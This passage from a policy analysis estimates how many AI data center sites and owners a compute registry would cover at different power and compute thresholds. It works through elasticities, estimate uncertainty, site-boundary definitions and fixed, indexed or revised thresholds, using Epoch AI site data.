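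OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are the only companies known or likely to be major tenants at other companies' sites above the threshold. There must be many smaller tenants, because Epoch AI thinks most AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to the leading developers. A cloud company can divide a site among hundreds of customers, so a tenant rule would need its own threshold for how much computing a customer rents, added up across sites. A developer that rented 5,000 H100e at each of 12 sites would have 60,000 in total, more than the executive order's threshold, without being a large tenant anywhere. Google and Meta would also have to register as users of their own chips, because a list of tenants would otherwise leave them out.

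Identifying operators is a larger problem outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for about 410 of 775 projects (derived), which suggests that a worldwide registry based on operators would begin with gaps in many countries.

### Why lower thresholds add few owners at first

Lowering the threshold from 100 to 20 MW adds 22 known American sites but only two known owners, Core42 and Nebius. Worldwide, it adds 29 sites and three owners, the third being Firmus, which owns the chips at a site in Melbourne (derived).

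A company enters the registry when its largest site reaches the threshold. Its smaller sites add filings when they reach it, but they don't add owners. Of the seven known sites between 20 and 50 MW, two belong to CoreWeave, one to Microsoft and one to Huawei, all of which already have larger sites. A fifth belongs to Firmus, the only owner that is certainly new. The other two, Vantage TX1 in Texas and Start Campus in Portugal, have no chip owner assigned.

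At very low thresholds the pattern should reverse. Suppose five companies each have ten sites, ranging from 10 to 100 MW in steps of ten, and 50 universities each have one 1 MW cluster. A 100 MW threshold would cover five sites and five owners. A 10 MW threshold would cover 50 sites but still five owners, and a 1 MW threshold would cover 100 sites and 55 owners. The number of owners hardly changes until the threshold is low enough to include the many organisations with one cluster each, and then it rises quickly.

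### Where smaller owners enter

Smaller cloud companies are already close to the executive order's threshold. Core42's site has 71,753 H100e and 58 MW of IT power, Nebius's has 56,847 H100e and 50 MW, and Firmus's has 46,488 H100e and 41 MW. Lowering a threshold from 100,000 to 40,000 H100e would add all three companies. There are probably more such companies than the data show, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out small American sites.

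Governments and universities own none of the sites assigned to an owner here. The US government's Frontier supercomputer would have to be registered only if the threshold were about 7,000 H100e or lower. New government projects could have to register at much higher thresholds. Japan's planned national AI site would have nearly five times as much compute as the executive order's threshold, although a company could end up owning the chips.

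For universities, cost is a better guide than the site lists. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 10,000 of them would cost about $310 million and 1,000 about $31 million (derived). Few universities could afford 10,000, but a rich university or a national research program could probably afford 1,000. The first universities would therefore probably have to register at a threshold somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e, and large numbers of them only at a threshold well below 1,000. If computing became cheaper, universities would start having to register at higher thresholds.

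Whether these groups would have to register also depends on the wording of each law. The Commerce Department's definition of "company" named academic institutions and research centers, so a university with a large enough cluster would have had to report. California exempts publicly owned facilities and publicly funded research sites, which would keep many public institutions off its registry at any threshold.

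## How registry size changes when the threshold moves

Raising a threshold of 100 MW of IT power by 10 percent would remove four or five of the 39 known AI sites from a worldwide registry. Lowering it by 10 percent would add about three. The same changes to a 20 MW threshold would affect no known site (derived). The count also depends on errors in the estimates, on how a law groups buildings into sites, and on the date. The date has mattered most so far. The executive order's threshold covered about three known sites in September 2024 and covers at least 61 today.

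### Elasticity between neighboring thresholds

The counts of known sites give the threshold elasticity directly, without a fitted curve. If N1 sites meet a lower threshold T1 and N2 sites meet a higher threshold T2, the average elasticity between the two is:

elasticity = ln(N1 / N2) / ln(T2 / T1)

Raising the threshold from 100 to 500 MW reduces the worldwide count from 39 to 5. The elasticity is therefore ln(39 ÷ 5) ÷ ln(500 ÷ 100), or about 1.28.

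The first table uses the worldwide counts of known sites and owners by IT power, from Epoch AI data dated September 4 to November 30, 2026. Some owner counts are ranges because some sites' owners are unknown. At 500 MW and above, each site has a different owner (derived).

| Change in threshold, MW | Sites | Elasticity, sites | Owners | Elasticity, owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 69 to 68 | 0.02 | – | – |
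| 20 to 50 | 68 to 61 | 0.12 | 12–26 to 11–23 | 0.09–0.13 |
| 50 to 100 | 61 to 39 | 0.65 | 11–23 to 9–18 | 0.29–0.35 |
| 100 to 500 | 39 to 5 | 1.28 | 9–18 to 5 | 0.37–0.80 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 5 to 2 | 1.32 | 5 to 2 | 1.32 |

The second table covers compute thresholds. It uses the earlier set of 56 sites, because the sites found later were not counted at the other compute thresholds (derived).

| Change in threshold, H100e | Sites worldwide | Elasticity | US sites | Elasticity |
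|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 50,500 | 56 to 46 | 0.12 | 46 to 40 | 0.09 |
| 50,500 to 100,000 | 46 to 32 | 0.53 | 40 to 30 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 32 to 6 | 1.04 | 30 to 6 | 1.00 |
| 500,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 to 2 | 1.58 | 6 to 2 | 1.58 |

The elasticity is highest at the highest thresholds, but few sites are that large. Of the doublings, the one from 50 to 100 MW removes the most sites, 22. The choice between H.R. 9183's 50 MW threshold and H.R. 9340's 100 MW threshold therefore affects more known AI sites than a choice between 20 and 25 MW, which does not change the count.

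The values in the bottom row of each table are also sensitive to small changes in the number of sites. If one more site had 1,000 MW, the last elasticity in the first table would drop from 1.32 to 0.74 (derived).

The values at small thresholds are low mostly because Epoch AI's list is missing small sites. At the elasticity of about 0.9 that best fits chip sales, halving a small threshold would increase the registry by 87 percent (2^0.9 = 1.87, derived), compared with one or two percent based on the known sites. The 87 percent figure is more plausible for AI sites. Neither figure applies to a threshold that covers all data centers.

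As the threshold moves between 50 and 500 MW, the number of owners covered changes less than the number of sites, because a company stays on the registry as long as its largest site meets the threshold.

Elasticity is an average over a range, so it doesn't show where sites cluster within that range. Sites do cluster around the executive order's threshold of 1e20 operations per second, or 50,500 H100e. Lowering the threshold to 45,000 H100e would add at least three sites: Microsoft's SAT14 in San Antonio, Firmus's site in Melbourne and Stream Phoenix. Raising it to 57,000 H100e would remove at least three others: CoreWeave's site in Norway, Huawei's in Wuhu and Nebius's in New Jersey (derived).

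### Sites too close to the threshold to call

Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in 80 percent of cases, so a site is doubtful at a threshold T if its estimate is between T ÷ 1.4 and 1.4 × T. The table counts doubtful sites worldwide. Its first row uses the 56-site set, and its last column gives the result if every estimate were wrong by the full factor in the same direction (derived).

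| Threshold | Count | Doubtful sites above | Doubtful sites below | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 operations per second | 46 | 6 | 6 | 40–52 |
| 100 MW | 39 | 5 | 10 | 34–49 |
| 500 MW | 5 | 2 | At least 2 | 3 to at least 7 |
| 1,000 MW | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0–3 |

These ranges are wider than the likely error, because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on the true value. A site listed at 1.4 times the threshold then has a 10 percent chance of actually being below it, and a site listed exactly at the threshold has a 50 percent chance. The average across the band is about 27 percent. With twelve doubtful sites, the count at 1e20 would typically be off by one or two (derived).

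At a threshold of 1,000 MW, the same method gives Colossus 2, listed at 1,246 MW, an 80 percent chance of actually exceeding it. New Carlisle, listed at 1,037 MW, has a 55 percent chance, so the chance that both exceed it is about 44 percent. Abilene, listed at 824 MW, has a 23 percent chance (derived). The odds for Colossus 2 and Abilene probably assume too much error in the estimates, since companies have disclosed unusually good data on both sites.

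The assumption of independent errors is weakest for compute thresholds, because a mistake by Epoch AI about which chips a company was buying would affect several sites at once. Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis of record-setting sites used a wider margin for computing capacity, a factor of 1.5 for most sites and 1.3 for the record holders. That margin adds at least one doubtful site at the 1e20 threshold, Core42's in New York State, which has 71,753 H100e.

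The same analysis allows for an error of six months in most opening dates, which matters because so many sites have opened recently. Excluding a duplicate row and one Chinese site whose estimate Epoch AI has since cut, Epoch AI's June table has 33 operating sites above 1e20. If every site had opened six months later than recorded, there would have been 20 (derived). The date errors are very unlikely to all be in the same direction, but even a partial delay could change the count more than the errors in size do.

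The uncertainty band mainly affects forecasts and enforcement. It matters less for the registry itself, because owners know the size of their own sites. An agency that wanted to be fairly sure of reaching every known site above 100 MW could write to the owners of the 49 sites estimated at 71 MW or more and ask for each site's actual capacity.

### Where one site ends and the next begins

Changing the definition of a site can change the count even if the threshold stays the same. The table shows how many entries six places would have at 1e20 operations per second under three definitions (derived). The Google row combines Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs because, according to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis groups Google's Omaha-area campuses together, including Council Bluffs.

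| Place | Epoch AI's sites | Each building alone | Neighboring sites combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| New Carlisle, first seven buildings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta Hillsboro 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| QTS Richmond | 3 | Unknown | 1 |
| Lake Mariner | 2 | Unknown | 1 |
| Google around Omaha | 3 | Unknown | 1 |

Combining neighboring sites in these six places removes five entries, and treating Google's Columbus and New Albany sites in Ohio as one would remove another. Together, these changes would reduce the worldwide count from 61 to 55. Raising the threshold by about a fifth would reduce the count by the same amount, given the elasticity of 0.53 found just above 1e20 (derived).

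Counting each building separately has a less predictable effect. New Carlisle's first seven buildings would all fall below a threshold of 1e20, but the 14 that Amazon is adding would average about 66,000 H100e and would all qualify. Both groups would qualify under a threshold of 50 MW of IT power, because the old buildings average 57 MW and the new ones 63 MW (derived).

Small errors in power estimates also matter more when buildings are identical. With a threshold of 150 MW of facility power per building, Abilene would have no entries at Epoch AI's chosen estimate of 147 MW and eight at its highest, 190 MW. Applying the 150 MW threshold to the whole campus avoids this, because no plausible error would bring Abilene's total near 150 MW.

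A data center built in phases can be counted more than once. Epoch AI's older cluster dataset has separate rows for the second and third phases of Abilene. The second-phase row lists 300,001 chips, 100,000 of which seem to be carried over from the first phase. Adding up the rows would count some chips twice. A registry that took a new filing for each phase would need to link each filing to the earlier ones.

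A registry could set the boundary a third way, by borrowing a test from the Affordability and Jobs Act. The act's grid-cost rule adds together data centers under common ownership or control, according to The Legal 500's summary.

If a registry applied the same idea to the executive order's 1e20 threshold, it would add three of the nine known operating sites below the threshold: CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia; Microsoft's SAT14; and SpaceXAI's site in Atlanta. Each belongs to a company that is already far above 1e20. The worldwide count would rise from 61 sites to 64, with no new owners (derived).

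The effect on unlisted sites could be much larger. If the biggest companies kept a total of 1 million H100e in server rooms of 5,000 each, an owner-wide rule would add 200 entries (derived from hypothetical figures). Such a rule would keep an owner from avoiding registration by splitting one big cluster among many small rooms, provided the authority could prove who owned them. It would also require Amazon to list rooms that pose no more risk than a university's. Requiring one filing per owner, with an attached list of sites, would reduce the paperwork.

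The act also counts a phased project at its expected final size. Of the 86 sites in Globaia's September copy, 85 would have at least 20 MW of IT power when complete. The exception, SpaceXAI's 17 MW Atlanta installation, would still be covered because of common ownership. All 86 would therefore meet the test, including sites with no power yet (derived).

Planned size is a poor guide to the size a project will reach if construction has not started. Uptime Institute, a data center research company, tracked 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026 (*Giant data centers 1H26*, 2026). That is more than all the known AI sites of that size in operation, although the proposals are not limited to AI. The company expected developers to build half of such proposals, and half of those to reach their planned power (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). At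 those rates, developers would build about 42 of the 84, and about 21 would reach their planned power (derived). A registry that accepted proposals would need a rule for removing abandoned ones.

### How fast a fixed threshold fills up

When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, 1e20 operations per second was close to the capacity of the world's largest sites. Google's Papillion site had become the largest in August, with 80,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's June table. Colossus 1 passed it in early September with 100,000 and had 200,000 by February 2025.

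The table below applies the threshold to past dates. The last row combines data from September to November 2026, and all other rows use the June table. The final column is for comparison with an indexed threshold (derived).

| Date | Largest site, H100e | Known sites at 1e20 or more | 1e20 as a share of the largest | Known sites at half the largest or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2024 | 100,000 | 3 | 51% | 3 |
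| February 28, 2025 | 200,000 | 6 | 25% | 1 |
| September 30, 2025 | 300,000 | 14 | 17% | 4 or 5 |
| June 11, 2026 | 760,000 | 33 | 7% | 5 |
| November 30, 2026 | 1,475,000 | 61 | 3% | 5 |

The three sites in September 2024 were Papillion, Colossus 1 and Google's New Albany, which reached 54,000 H100e only in the middle of that month. They belonged to two companies, a number within the Commerce Department's range of zero to 15.

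The early counts are probably too low. The June table begins in August 2024, so a site that was already running would not appear until its next recorded observation. Six sites first appear after September 2024 with more than 50,500 H100e but less than the record at the time. If all six were already that large, the first count would be nine (derived). Some of the sites added after June were probably already running, so part of the last increase, from 33 to 61, comes from finding existing sites.

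The power law can be used to project such growth. If every site grows by a factor of g, the sites above a fixed threshold T afterward are those that were above T ÷ g before, so the count rises by a factor of g^a, where a is the elasticity. If every site doubled in size and a were 0.9, the number of known sites above 1e20 would rise from 61 to about 114 (61 × 2^0.9). Values of 0.6 and 1.0 for a give 92 and 122 (derived).

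The formula's accuracy has varied. From September 2025 to June 2026 the largest site grew by a factor of 2.5, which predicts an increase from 14 sites to 32, and the table shows 33. Over the year before that, the largest site tripled, which predicts an increase from 3 sites to 8, but the table shows 14 (derived). The close match in the later period is partly luck, because sites do not all grow together. Papillion stayed the same size throughout. Of the 19 sites that passed the threshold in the later period, six were already in the table at a smaller size and 13 were new or newly recorded.

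The number of sites above a fixed power threshold grows more slowly than the number above a fixed compute threshold, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for power has doubled every ten. If all sites grew at those rates for a year and a were 0.9 for both measures, the count above a fixed compute threshold would rise by a factor of 2.9 and the count above a fixed power threshold by 2.1 (derived). These rates are for the largest sites, and ordinary sites may grow more slowly. Epoch AI's range for the growth of the computing record is also wide, from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, because it is based on only ten record-setting observations.

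### Fixed, indexed or revised

A fixed threshold is predictable. A developer planning a 200,000 H100e site for 2028 can tell today that it would have to register under a 1e20 threshold. A fixed threshold also lets an authority learn early about sites that later become very large. For example, Abilene passed 1e20 about fourteen months before Epoch AI recorded it above a million H100e. The drawback is that the registry could double every year or so, with more and more entries far below the frontier.

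An indexed threshold rises with the largest site. Epoch AI's cluster dataset used one until the end of 2024, set at 1 percent of the leading cluster. A fixed threshold quickly shrinks relative to the largest site. Epoch AI has since required 1,000 H100s, which equaled 1 percent of the leading cluster at the end of 2024 but is now about 0.07 percent of the largest site (derived).

If the executive order had set its threshold at half the computing capacity of the largest site, the registry would have stayed between one and five known sites, as the last column of the table shows. The 1e20 threshold was roughly at that level in September 2024. A registry of that size would suit an agency with a few inspectors who are interested only in the frontier.

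But sites would have entered and left the registry for reasons outside their owners' control. Abilene would have entered in December 2025 with about 250,000 H100e, left in March 2026 when New Carlisle grew to 690,000, and returned in May after doubling in size (derived). Any company in that position would have trouble planning, and the authority would have stopped tracking Abilene during two months of construction.

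An index at 1 percent would cause similar trouble for the smallest registered sites. On November 27, 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e, so the threshold would have been 11,120 and SpaceXAI's Atlanta site, at 11,470, would have qualified. Three days later, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000. SpaceXAI's expansion in Memphis would thus have raised the threshold to 14,750 and removed the company's Atlanta site from the registry (derived).

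The index for the cluster dataset avoids some of this by testing each system only when it first opens, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calls a moving definition. A registry could do the same and keep every site that had ever qualified. With the threshold at half the capacity of the largest site, at least 11 sites would have entered on one or more of the five dates in the table (derived), a much smaller increase than from 3 to 61. The authority would still need to know the size of the largest site. If the true capacity of Colossus 2 differed from the estimate by up to Epoch AI's factor of 1.3, the threshold could be as low as 567,000 H100e, with at least six known sites above it, or as high as 959,000 H100e, with two (derived).

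An index also stabilizes the count only while the largest site grows as fast as the others, and it may not. Epoch AI projects that the largest site's power will reach 1,925 MW in March 2028, only about 1.5 times what Colossus 2 has now, whereas doubling every ten months would almost triple Colossus 2's current power by then (derived). Many smaller sites are due to grow, so an indexed registry would grow too.

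The third option is for an agency to revise the threshold at set intervals. It could base each revision on companies' filings, which would be more accurate than satellite estimates, and notify companies before each change. Suppose the agency wants about 30 sites in the registry and reviews the threshold every year. If the computing capacity of sites grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total recently has, and a is 0.9, the registry would reach about 71 sites before each review. With a review every two years, it would reach about 170 (derived).

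The agency could also lower the threshold, which an index tied to the largest site would do only if that site shrank. Lowering it matters if the purpose is to find anyone who could train a dangerous model, because the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Lowering the threshold at that rate would multiply the number of registered sites by about 2.7 a year even if no site grew, and by about 6.4 if sites grew 2.6-fold a year (derived). The agency would soon run out of staff and have to choose between a stable registry and a constant level of protection.

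Revising the threshold requires an agency that keeps its authority and acts on time. The Commerce Department had not finished its rule when the executive order lost its force. A statute could reduce that risk by setting a fixed threshold that stays in force until the agency changes it. For a registry meant to list new sites early, this seems the best of the three designs, provided the first threshold is low enough to cover sites well before they reach the frontier.
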